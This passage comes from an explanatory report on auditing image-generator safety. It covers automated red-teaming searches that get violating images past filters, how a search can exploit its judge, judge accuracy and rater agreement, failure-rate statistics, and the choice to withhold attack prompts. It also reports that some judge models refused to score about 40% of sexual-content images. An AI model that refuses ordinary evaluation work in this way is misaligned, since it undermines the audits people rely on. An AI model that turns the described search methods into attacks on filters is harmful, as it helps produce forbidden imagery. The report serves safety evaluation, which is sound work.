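Quaye and colleagues conclude that the expanded collection is about as effective as the original and more consistent than the versions with a single ingredient. The table supports this only weakly. NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion filter both detect sexual content, but after the expansion NudeNet flagged fewer images and the Stable Diffusion filter flagged more than twice as many. The first row also covers images that participants picked as harmful, whereas the last row covers every image from the new prompts.

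The detectors are an especially poor test of the bias prompts because a nudity detector can't tell whether a picture stereotypes anyone. NudeNet flagged 31% of the images from those prompts, not much less than the 36% for sexual prompts, but the 31% doesn't measure how many of the bias prompts worked.

The gain in geographic variety is clearer. The original prompts named 58 places, and the expanded collection 535. The Shannon entropy of the places rose from 5.28 to 7.48, which is like going from 39 equally common places to 179. Some of the increase was inevitable, since the new collection is almost 28 times as large and one of the seven approaches was to change the place. Even so, an auditor can use this method to extend a test to countries that the original participants overlooked.

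Automated prompt expansion cannot supply local knowledge that neither the participants nor the language models have. Quaye and colleagues warn that it can repeat biases in the original prompts, and that language models trained mostly on English may rely on stereotypes of unfamiliar places. The communities in *Going PLACES* could find harms that automated expansion would miss.

### What a search result proves

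*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof". One confirmed failure disproves the claim that the system never produces forbidden images. For the most serious harms, one failure may be enough reason to delay a release. The tester should save the image and settings, then run the prompt again with new seeds to find out how often it fails.

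The tester should also check whether the search achieved anything that repeating ordinary requests would not have. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study and sent each one 50 times, unchanged, to the language model Llama 2. By their judge's count, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the earlier study, the best of 17 specially designed methods succeeded with 88%, though with a different judge. For an image generator, the tester can repeat ordinary requests until they have produced as many images as the search did, then compare the results.

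A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Kharlapenko and colleagues built a test system from an open-weight image model and an adjustable commercial filter. With a lenient filter, an earlier search method obtained violating images 13% of the time. With a strict filter, it found none, even when they trained it against that filter. They also tried the original ART models on the strict system, and human reviewers confirmed no violations. Their own method found failures on the strict system in about 3% of prompts in a small trial, according to the automated judge. An auditor with only the earlier results might have concluded that the system was safe.

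A search that finds no failing prompts is more informative if the auditor has first shown that the method works, for example by planting a known weakness in a copy of the system and checking that the search finds it. This test at least rules out a broken tool as the reason for finding nothing. The auditor should also report the search budget, the starting prompts and the instructions. Feffer and colleagues argue that results cannot be interpreted without the instructions, because the instructions limit which harms a search can find.

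Neither kind of result gives the failure rate for ordinary users. Corso and colleagues describe a method called importance sampling that can, in principle, convert one into the other. If u(p) is the probability that an ordinary user sends prompt p, and r(p) is the probability that the tester sends it, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ [u(pᵢ) / r(pᵢ)] × fᵢ

where N is the number of prompts and fᵢ is 1 if prompt i fails and 0 if it doesn't. A failure that the search tries far more often than users do therefore counts for little. The method works only if the search has some chance of trying every failing prompt that users might send. For an image generator, the tester seldom knows either probability for a particular prompt, and r(p) keeps changing as the search learns.

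A rough version with the candle results shows the problem. The shares of ordinary requests are invented too:

| Kind of scene | Prompts that failed | Share of ordinary requests | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 5 of 8 | 2% | 1.25% |
| Bedtime | 2 of 4 | 3% | 1.5% |
| Castle | 1 of 4 | 1% | 0.25% |
| Everything else | 0 of 4 | 94% | 0% |

In the search, 40% of prompts failed, but the weighted estimate for ordinary requests is only 3%. That estimate is fragile because it assumes that four prompts about picnics and ships represent 94% of requests. If 5% of that 94% really failed, the overall rate would be 7.7%, and the tester would still have had an 81% chance of seeing no failures in four tries. The publisher should estimate the rate from a random sample of real requests and reserve the search for finding specific failures, such as the birthday cakes.

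### Keeping the results out of the wrong hands

A program that finds failing prompts for an auditor can also find them for someone who wants the forbidden images. A published list of those prompts is even more useful to that person because it requires no searching. Researchers have therefore published some of their work and withheld the rest.

Kharlapenko and colleagues restrict their searches to clearly prohibited content and coordinate with the affected companies before publication. They withhold the prompts, the strategies that produced them and the unsafe images. They plan to release their software, the test system and their criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury, but not those for hate and suicide, which they consider easier to misuse. Other researchers can then check the method on the test system without receiving ready-made attacks on a commercial service.

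Earlier projects differed in what they released. Adversarial Nibbler published its prompts so that developers could test their models, but did not report which model had produced each failure, partly to avoid advertising weaknesses. ART released its datasets and models. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye et al.) released its code and the original prompts but kept the 27,650 new ones private. Withholding the new prompts makes it harder for outsiders to misuse the collection directly, though anyone with access to similar language models could use the code to make another.

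If an auditor withholds the prompts, outsiders cannot check whether the claimed failures are real or whether the judge was too strict. The auditor can partly address this by giving the full record to the developer and, under a confidentiality agreement, to a second auditor who repeats a sample of the tests. The public report can still include the criterion, the budget, the number of images per prompt and the share of failures that people confirmed.

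Notifying the developer helps only if the developer acts, as Mindgard's experience with OpenAI showed. Researchers therefore need a contact who can get a fix made, and an agreed publication date so that a company cannot suppress the finding by ignoring it. With open weights, even a quick fix protects only people who install the new version. It is safest to search such a model before release, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

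## How is an image judged to be a failure?

Every failure rate in an audit depends on the judge, which may be a person or a model. The judge may mistake red paint for blood and count a harmless picture as a failure, or overlook a wound and count a harmful picture as safe. Auditors therefore have to test the judge before they can trust the failure rate.

### People, classifiers and model judges

Human raters look at each picture and apply the written criterion. They can recognize satire, a local symbol or an insult that depends on context. But they are slow and expensive, they often disagree, and some of the pictures upset them.

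A narrow classifier, such as the nudity detector NudeNet, recognizes only one kind of content. It uses little compute per image, so it can score every image in a large search, but an auditor who changes the criterion may have to train a new classifier.

An auditor can also give the written criterion to a vision-language model and ask whether an image meets it. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the criterion and the image, but not the prompt, and it returned a score from 0 to 1 with a short reason. They revised their criteria during small pilot runs when harmless images received high scores, then kept the wording fixed for the published comparisons. If the wording weren't fixed, a tester could keep adjusting the criterion until the results looked good.

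Some models used as judges refuse to score certain images. In a test with 582 images from searches for sexual content, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each left roughly 40% unscored. An auditor who counted unscored images as acceptable would underestimate the failure rate, perhaps badly if the judge had refused the most explicit ones.

### Measuring a judge's mistakes

To test an automated judge, the auditor has people label a sample of images and compares the two sets of verdicts. Suppose people find 40 violations among 200 images:

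| | People: violation | People: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the image | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Judge passes the image | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of violations flagged, come straight from the table:

precision = 30 / 60 = 0.50

recall = 30 / 40 = 0.75

The judge's labels match people's on 160 of the 200 images, or 80%, which is the same score a judge that never flagged anything would get.

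Precision depends on how common violations are. This judge flags 75% of violations and about 19% of acceptable images. If only 20 of 1,000 images were violations, it would flag 15 of them and about 184 acceptable images, so its precision would fall to 0.08. An auditor who measures precision on hostile prompts can't assume the same precision on ordinary requests.

If the judge gives scores, the auditor can trade recall for precision by raising the threshold at which an image counts as a violation. On the 582 images, raising Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased its precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but cut its recall from 0.84 to 0.39. A lower threshold is better for a search when people will check the results, because they can discard false alarms but won't see violations the judge missed.

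### How often people agree

These calculations treat the human labels as correct, but people also disagree with one another. A common measure of their agreement is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of raters who give an image the same label, averaged over the images. Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance if the raters assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

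Suppose raters call 20% of images violations and 80% acceptable. Two raters choosing at random in those proportions would agree 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time. If the real raters agree 84% of the time, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. The raw 84% overstates their consistency because most images are acceptable and easy to agree on.

### A calibrated judge for nudity

Kharlapenko and colleagues collected human labels for about 1,300 images from several generators. The annotators marked each image as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as failures. For nudity, kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the generator. The researchers then compared NudeNet, which earlier red-teaming studies had often used, with Gemini and its written criterion:

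| Generator | Violations in sample | Gemini precision | Gemini recall | NudeNet precision | NudeNet recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 of 164 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| GPT Image 2 | 21 of 64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 of 87 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

NudeNet detected only one of the 22 violations from Nano Banana 2. It did much better on Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, where its recall was 0.55. This is probably because stricter services have their own image checks, which remove obvious nudity and leave the kind that classifiers tend to miss. An auditor who judges images with a classifier similar to the developer's filter will therefore miss many of the failures that the filter missed.

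Gemini found most of the violations, but between a third and a half of the images it flagged were not violations. InternVL2, another vision-language model, was less precise. In a sample of graphic violence from Nano Banana 2, it found all 20 violations but flagged about 100 of the 104 images.

People agreed less about other harms. On images from DALL·E 3, kappa was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. Gemini's precision was about 0.5 in all four categories, and it found only 37% of the suicide violations. Some of Gemini's apparent mistakes may reflect uncertainty about the correct label. For instance, a red liquid may look like blood while the objects around it suggest something harmless.

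The labels also have weaknesses. They came from members of the research team, who had an interest in the results, so labels from outsiders would be stronger evidence. The annotators received little guidance, whereas Gemini had a detailed criterion, which may explain some of the disagreement among the annotators and between them and Gemini. The main nudity sample deliberately included extra images that Gemini had given high scores, so it underrepresented violations that Gemini missed. This probably made Gemini's recall look better than it was.

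An auditor can avoid these problems by giving people and the model the same criterion, hiring raters from outside the project, and drawing the sample at random from the images in the audit.

### How a search exploits its judge

Suppose a generator never produces a violation, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its images. With three images per prompt, each prompt has a 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% chance of at least one false alarm, so a search of 833 prompts would report about 119 false failures.

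A search that uses earlier results to write new prompts will produce more of the prompts whose images the judge wrongly marks as failures. The reported failure rate then rises even though the generator is no less safe.

Kharlapenko and colleagues found signs of this when they rescored earlier methods. They rebuilt one method from its published description, and the kind of judge that method uses counted 55 of 75 prompts as successes. When Gemini rescored the same images with the calibrated criterion, it counted only 5. Gemini makes mistakes too, and people did not check its count. But if all 55 had been real successes, even a judge that missed 30% of violations would have found about 38.

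They also ran the original code for a method called RPG-RT on DALL·E 3. Judged by NudeNet, the method succeeded with 17 of 33 prompts. Gemini flagged three violating images in 990 attempts, so by that measure at most three prompts succeeded.

A better judge can guide a search toward real failures, but an auditor should not use the same judge to measure the improvement. For example, the method that relied on a lenient filter got no violating images past it until Gemini guided the search, and then it succeeded 13% of the time. Gemini also scored the results, so some of the gain may be images that Gemini wrongly scored as violating. The researchers had people check the images from their own searches. In the nudity searches on DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2, people confirmed between 44% and 66% of the apparent failures.

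*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of language models. One method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful method, but it was the least successful after a correction for false alarms. The paper also reports that safety judges did little better than chance. People had labelled only responses that one automated judge had already flagged, though, so this result covers only difficult cases.

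*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 50% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, three flags give an 87.5% chance of at least one real violation. But three images from the same prompt may all be wrongly flagged for the same red paint, so a person should check them before anyone reports a violation.

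### Correcting a failure rate

When people cannot check every flagged image, the auditor can multiply the judge's failure rate by its precision. In a search for graphic violence on DALL·E 3, Gemini flagged at least one image for 10.1% of the prompts. In a labelled sample from the same system and category, people confirmed 53% of the images it flagged. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore estimated the prompt failure rate as

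10.1% × 0.53 = 5.4%

This is a better estimate than 10.1%, but it is still uncertain. The precision was measured on only about 40 flagged images, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from 0.37 to 0.67, and the corrected rate anywhere from 3.8% to 6.8%. The correction also applies a precision measured on single images to whole prompts. A prompt with two flagged images is more likely to include a real violation than a prompt with one, so the true rate may be higher.

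Multiplying by precision also ignores the violations that the judge missed. In the table of 200 images, the judge flagged 30%, and multiplying by its precision of 0.50 gives 15%, although the true rate is 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that accounts for both kinds of mistake:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

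Specificity is the share of acceptable images that the judge passes, which is 130 / 160 = 0.8125 in the example. The corrected failure rate is (0.30 + 0.8125 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.8125 − 1) = 20%, which matches the rate from the human labels.

The match is exact only because both sets of figures come from the same 200 images. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that such a correction is useful only if the labelled sample is large enough and represents the material being tested. In its example from language models, the corrected difference between two test conditions could have been anything from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so the result did not show which condition was better.

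A judge's precision can also change when the generator changes. For self-injury, Gemini's precision was 0.48 on images from DALL·E 3 and 0.93 on images from Nano Banana 2. A developer who replaces the generator should have people label a new sample. If the judge flags only a few images, it is simpler to have people check them all.

### Ten judgements from one grader

For Images 2.0, OpenAI ran its automated grader ten times on each image at high reasoning effort and took the consensus of the ten judgements. OpenAI does not say how many had to agree.

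Repeating a judgement helps when the grader's mistakes are random. If each judgement had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of ten would be wrong 0.6% of the time, and the ten would tie another 2.6% of the time. But if the grader cannot distinguish red paint from blood in a picture, it may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

The correlation between the judgements' errors, ρ, determines how much repetition helps. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a formula that converts n related votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

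effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same language model on one text-comparison test. At a correlation of 0.7, ten votes are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. OpenAI has not published the correlation for its image grader.

Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies on pairs of text answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. By the formula, their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), also using text, found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent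 to about two independent judges.

Even unanimous judges can be wrong. For several kinds of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the safety judges almost always agreed with one another but not with people. The auditor should therefore check the judges' consensus against human labels, just as they would check a single judge's verdicts. OpenAI did not publish the precision or recall of its grader's consensus against human labels.

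Missed violations matter especially for OpenAI's result because every image that the grader passed counted as safe. In the standard mode, the grader passed 2,427 of 3,112 images. If 1% of the passed images were violations, the grader missed about 24, almost as many as the 27 that OpenAI reported as getting past both of its checks. The checks might have stopped some of these, but if the grader and the monitor tend to miss the same violations, many would have reached the user.

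### Who the raters are and why they disagree

An auditor can test human raters too. For Adversarial Nibbler, Quaye and colleagues mixed examples with known answers into each rater's work, making up 10% of the total. The professional raters judged 92% of these images and 82% of these prompts correctly. One rater scored low on prompts, but the organizers concluded that this person was working carefully and chose "unsure" more often. These tests check whether raters follow the policy, not whether the policy covers what other people find harmful.

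Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Whose View of Safety?* with 1,000 prompts and images from the same contest. They recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and each image received at least 20 to 30 ratings. Agreement was only 0.24 on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The researchers had deliberately favored images that had split the trained raters, so people would probably agree more about a typical set.

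The average differences between groups were small. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a white rater was 0.57. Both would have been 0.50 if the groups had rated alike.

Small average differences can change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated audits in which a panel of five people from one group and a panel of five from outside it rated each image. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the outside panel passed. The auditor should keep the individual ratings as well as the majority verdict. The trained raters and two automated classifiers also missed many of the bias images that the larger group of raters considered harmful.

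A model may be able to imitate some of these views, but not yet well enough to replace the people who hold them. Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small Gemma model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would. The correlation between its scores and the group's ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak, though larger models might do better.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, analyzed 5,372 comments from the same 637 raters to find out why they had given their ratings. A third of the raters left no comments, so the reasons come only from those who did. Some objected to distorted faces or to pictures that did not match the prompt. One wrote of a picture with red paint: "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood". Raters also tended to think the pictures would harm other people more than themselves, so the same person can rate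 a picture's harm differently depending on whether the question is about themselves or others.

How the auditor should handle a disagreement between raters depends on its cause. If raters disagree about whether something is paint or blood, the criterion should specify whether things that look like blood count. If a badly drawn face disturbs them, the auditor can record image quality separately. But raters may understand a picture the same way and still disagree about whether it demeans a group. Clearer instructions won't settle that, so the auditor should report how each group of raters voted.

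### Protecting the people who look

The work can also upset raters. In their comments, they mentioned fear more often than any other emotion, and some described pictures as distressing or said that they "gave me the chills". To limit exposure, Rastogi and colleagues gave each person about 50 images. Raters saw the prompt first and could then view the picture or skip it. The researchers also encouraged breaks and pointed raters to psychological support.

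Letting raters skip images is humane, but it can distort the results because they may skip the worst ones. The auditor should report how many ratings are missing for each image and should not count a skipped image as acceptable.

An automated judge can reduce the number of pictures that people have to see. In the example with 200 images, reviewers could check the 60 flagged images and a random sample of the 140 that the judge passed. Without that sample, they would not find the violations that the judge missed. But half of the flagged images are violations, compared with a fifth of the full set, so the mix would be more upsetting to review. The auditor can mix in the sample of passed images and divide the flagged ones among more people, so that nobody spends a whole shift looking at the worst pictures.

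## What do measured failure rates show, and how can two versions be compared?

Even with a perfect judge, a failure rate depends on which images the auditor counts and which total they are divided by. OpenAI published both the counts and the percentages from its April 2026 test of Images 2.0, so readers can calculate several rates from the same images.

### Two percentages for the same 27 images

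In the standard mode, 685 of the 3,112 images broke OpenAI's policies, and the prompt and image checks together would have missed 27 of these. Dividing 27 by the 685 violations gives the miss rate of the checks, while dividing it by all 3,112 images gives the image failure rate of the whole system.

miss rate = 27 / 685 = 3.9%

image failure rate = 27 / 3,112 = 0.9%

A critic can truthfully say that one violating image in 25 gets past the checks, and OpenAI can truthfully say that 99.1% of the outputs were safe. The generator's violation rate connects the two figures:

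image failure rate = violation rate × miss rate = 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.9%

The 99.1% includes both the 2,427 images the grader found acceptable and the 658 violations the checks would have stopped. Without the checks, the figure would drop to 78%.

OpenAI also reported how many violations each check would have caught by itself. The other cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Image check catches | Image check misses | Total |
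|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check catches | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt check misses | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The image check alone would have missed 87 violations. Adding the prompt check cut that to 27, a reduction of more than two-thirds. If the two checks made mistakes independently, their separate miss rates of 12.7% and 22.8% would predict only 20 images missed by both, so some images were probably difficult for both checks.

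### Why a safer generator can make the filters look worse

OpenAI ran the same prompts through the thinking mode, which is meant to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. The first run produced so few violations that the company ran the prompts again to measure the checks more accurately.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
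| Violations the checks would stop | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations the checks would miss | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Image failure rate | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The checks missed about three times as large a share of the violations in thinking mode, which cancelled most of the generator's improvement.

Unchanged checks can miss a larger share of violations if the generator stops making the ones that are easiest to catch. Suppose a generator makes 200 obvious violations and 20 subtle ones, and the checks miss 1% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. They miss 8 of 220, or 3.6%. If training then removes 160 of the obvious violations, the checks miss about 6.4 of the remaining 60, or 11%. This may be what happened in the thinking mode, but OpenAI did not publish a breakdown that would confirm it.

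An auditor would judge the thinking mode more dangerous than the other mode by its miss rate, but more than three times as safe by its violation rate. For users of the hosted service, the image failure rate is what matters, and it is about equal for the two modes. The lower violation rate is still useful because it limits the damage if a check breaks or someone bypasses it.

### How much could chance explain?

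If OpenAI had written another 3,112 prompts of the same kind, the number of missed violations would probably not have been exactly 27. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result. Auditors can calculate it by a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For rare failures, the Wilson interval works well:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

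Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of images and z is 1.96. For 27 failures in 3,112 images, the interval runs from 0.60% to 1.26%, or about one image in 170 to one in 80. For the thinking mode, it runs from 0.65% to 1.08%. These intervals overlap so much that the test gives no reason to prefer either mode on image failure rate. The miss rates differ by more than chance would easily explain, since their intervals, 2.7% to 5.7% and 9.8% to 15.8%, don't overlap.

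The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down when a test finds no failures. It gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the auditor had proved the system perfect. The rule of three is a better guide. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

A test of 3,112 images with no failures would put the true failure rate below about 0.1%. With 39 prompts, the smallest number consistent with OpenAI's extremism results for Images 2.5, the limit is about 8%. To show that fewer than one image in a million fails, an auditor would need to test 3 million images without a failure.

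These formulas assume that the images are independent, which is doubtful for the thinking mode. Its 6,944 images came from the same 3,112 prompts, about 2.2 per prompt, and a prompt that fails once is more likely to fail again. If the correlation between images from the same prompt were 0.5, the 6,944 images would carry about as much information as 4,300 independent ones, by the same formula as for repeated votes by a judge, and the interval would be about a quarter wider. OpenAI could remove the need to guess this correlation by publishing how many different prompts produced the 58 missed images.

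An interval also doesn't account for the grader's mistakes, and it applies only to prompts like those in the test. Making the test ten times larger would narrow the interval without making the prompts any more like the requests people actually send.

### From hostile prompts to ordinary requests

As in the candle example, an auditor can estimate the failure rate in ordinary use only by weighting each kind of request by how common it is. A hostile test doesn't measure those weights, which vary widely between services. The nonprofit AI Forensics measured the mix of requests to image-editing pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The pages recorded requests but produced no pictures. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* reports that they received more than 1,000 requests in seven days. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests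 tried to undress someone.

Suppose an image editor's safeguards fail on 1% of requests to undress someone and never on other requests. On a service with the mix of requests that AI Forensics recorded, about 0.6% of all requests would produce a forbidden picture. On a service where only one request in 1,000 asked for this, the figure would be 0.001%. An audit with hostile prompts could give the same result for both services.

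A hostile test usually gives a higher failure rate than ordinary requests would, but that rate isn't a guaranteed upper limit. The joke prompt that Mindgard altered looked innocent, so a list of openly hostile requests would not have included anything like it.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Two versions are easier to compare than a version and the outside world, because the auditor can give both the same prompts. Say an auditor sends 1,000 prompts to an old version, A, and a new version, B, with one image per prompt:

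| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 30 | 15 |
| A passes | 4 | 951 |

A failed on 45 prompts and B on 34. If the auditor treated these as results from two unrelated sets of prompts, a standard test would give only weak evidence of an improvement. The p-value would be 0.21, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 21% of the time if the versions were equally safe.

McNemar's test uses the fact that the prompts were the same. The 30 prompts on which both versions failed and the 951 on which both passed reveal nothing about which is safer, so the test ignores them. It uses only the 19 prompts on which the versions differed. If neither version were safer, each of those prompts would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a coin. In general, with b prompts that only one version fails and c that only the other fails, where c is the smaller number,

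p-value = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, for i from 0 to c

where C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of b + c. Nineteen coin tosses split 15 to 4 or more unevenly about 2% of the time, so the same results now count as fairly strong evidence that B is safer. The advantage comes from removing differences between prompts, some of which are hard for any version.

Some of the 19 differences may be due to the random seed. The auditor can estimate how many by running A twice with different seeds and counting the prompts whose verdict changes. If many change, generating several images per prompt will give a clearer comparison.

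A paired comparison requires testing both versions on the same prompts, but those prompts become less useful if the developer fixes the failures on them one by one. The new version will then score better on them than on other wordings of the same requests. An auditor can keep some prompts secret from the people making the fixes and report the results on those separately.

### Images 2.5 against Images 2.0

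OpenAI used an exact McNemar test in its September 2026 card to compare Images 2.0 with both new models, the precise Sunburst and the fast Flare. The table gives the overall results and the share of unsafe pictures shown for some of the harms. Stars mark differences from Images 2.0 with a p-value below 0.05.

| Result for hostile prompts | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
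| Safe picture | 75.2% | 77.0%* | 79.4%* |
| Unsafe picture blocked | 23.1% | 21.9%* | 19.2%* |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Shown: sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Shown: violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Shown: wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |

Both new models made safe pictures more often than Images 2.0. Neither differed significantly from it, overall or in any category, in how often unsafe pictures got through, which is the outcome that matters most to users.

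The stars also need some caution, because OpenAI did not adjust for the number of tests it ran. It compared three outcomes for two models, overall and in nine categories, which makes 60 tests. Even if nothing had changed, about three of them would be expected to reach a p-value below 0.05 by chance. OpenAI starred 12 differences. Since an increase in safe pictures usually means a decrease in blocked ones, those 12 amount to about six separate findings. That is still more than chance would usually produce, so the generators probably did improve.

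Two versions may differ in safety even when a test finds no significant difference between them. OpenAI left the number of prompts out of the card, but its overall percentages fit 34, 44 and 51 failures in 3,112 prompts, the size of the April test, though they would also fit other totals. If the total was 3,112, Sunburst's true failure rate could be as much as 1.1 percentage points lower than that of Images 2.0, or about the same. Flare's could be anywhere from 0.8 points lower to 0.4 points higher. To show that a version is no worse than the last, an auditor should decide in advance how large an increase in the failure rate would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that threshold.

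Sunburst had 17 fewer failures than Images 2.0, but the difference was not significant on McNemar's test. On the same assumption, this means the versions failed mostly on different prompts, with no more than about ten in common. Either many of the failures depended on the random seed, or each version had weaknesses of its own. Publishing the four cells of the paired table would show how many failures were new.

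The results for single harms are much less certain. The rates for the sexual category are consistent with 193 prompts and four unsafe pictures from Images 2.0, two from Flare and one from Sunburst. The fall from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 0.52% for Sunburst may therefore represent only three pictures, and the increase for wrongdoing may represent one or two.

Images 2.0 has different failure rates in the two cards, 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but it may have changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards between the tests. The September test used the same prompts for all the versions, and Sunburst had a lower rate than Images 2.0, at 1.09%. Comparing that rate with the April figure would make the new model look worse.

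### What White Circle's search found

Kharlapenko and colleagues at the AI security company White Circle also ran their search on GPT-Image-2, the version of Images 2.0 that OpenAI offers to developers. The table gives prompt failure rates with three images per prompt. The nudity rates count only violations that people confirmed, and most of the other rates are corrected for the judge's precision.

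| Harm | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

GPT-Image-2 did best against the search for nudity, but the much older DALL·E 3 did better on self-injury and graphic violence. The nudity results are therefore a poor summary of each system's safety. Comparisons outside nudity are also uneven, because the researchers had to use a different model to write the self-injury and violence prompts for DALL·E 3, and they used smaller budgets for hate and suicide.

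Even for one system and one harm, the failure rate depends on the stage of the search. While the program was still looking for weaknesses in GPT-Image-2, 1.5% of its prompts produced confirmed nudity. Once it concentrated on the most successful approaches, the rate rose to 3.3%. For DALL·E 3, the rate rose from 5.2% to 13.3%. These rates reflect both how productive the search had become and how weak the safeguards were.

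News reports sometimes left out these details. Infobae's headline, *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026), attributed the 13% rate to ChatGPT, although it was the rate for DALL·E 3, which OpenAI had already retired.

White Circle then tested newer models. According to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, the prompt failure rate rose from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 to 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, and from 9.5% for Google's Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1. EURweb took its account from the site Startup Fortune. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, citing Ars Technica, also reports that White Circle found both newer systems much easier to defeat, but it gives no rates.

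The size of the increase depends on whether people confirmed the new violations. EURweb reports that the researchers used criteria calibrated against human reviewers, which could describe either the judge's verdicts or a human count. The older models' rates of 3.3% and 9.5% are human counts, while the judge's figures for the same models were 5.1% and 15.8%. If the new rates came from the judge alone, the increases would be from 5.1% to 7.8% and from 15.8% to 20.7%, much smaller than those measured from the human counts.

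The usual confidence interval is also too narrow when a search produced the prompts. With 1,500 images, White Circle could test 500 prompts, and about 16 failures among 500 independent prompts would give an interval of roughly 2% to 5%. But the prompts came from a few approaches that one search had found, and another search might have found better or worse ones. To measure that uncertainty, the auditor has to repeat the whole search several times on each version and compare the results.

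### How both sets of results can be true

The fairest comparison between the two companies' tests uses OpenAI's sexual category. On OpenAI's fixed prompts, the share of unsafe pictures shown fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 1.04% for Flare, but in White Circle's search, the failure rate for the corresponding models more than doubled.

| | OpenAI | White Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The same list for every version | Prompts that a program adapted to the system |
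| Harm | Sexual content, one of nine categories | Female nudity |
| What counts as a failure | An unsafe picture that would be shown | A violation in at least one of three images |
| Judge | OpenAI's automated grader | Gemini, with human checks in the original study |
| Access | OpenAI's own test system | Public API |
| Images 2.0 or GPT-Image-2 | 2.07% | 3.3% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 1.04% | 7.8% |

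The different denominators explain part of the gap between the columns. If 7.8% of prompts failed at least once in three images, then between 2.6% and 7.8% of all images were violating. The share is 2.6% if each failed prompt produced one violating image and 7.8% if each produced three. For GPT-Image-2, the same calculation gives 1.1% to 3.3%, a range that includes OpenAI's 2.07%.

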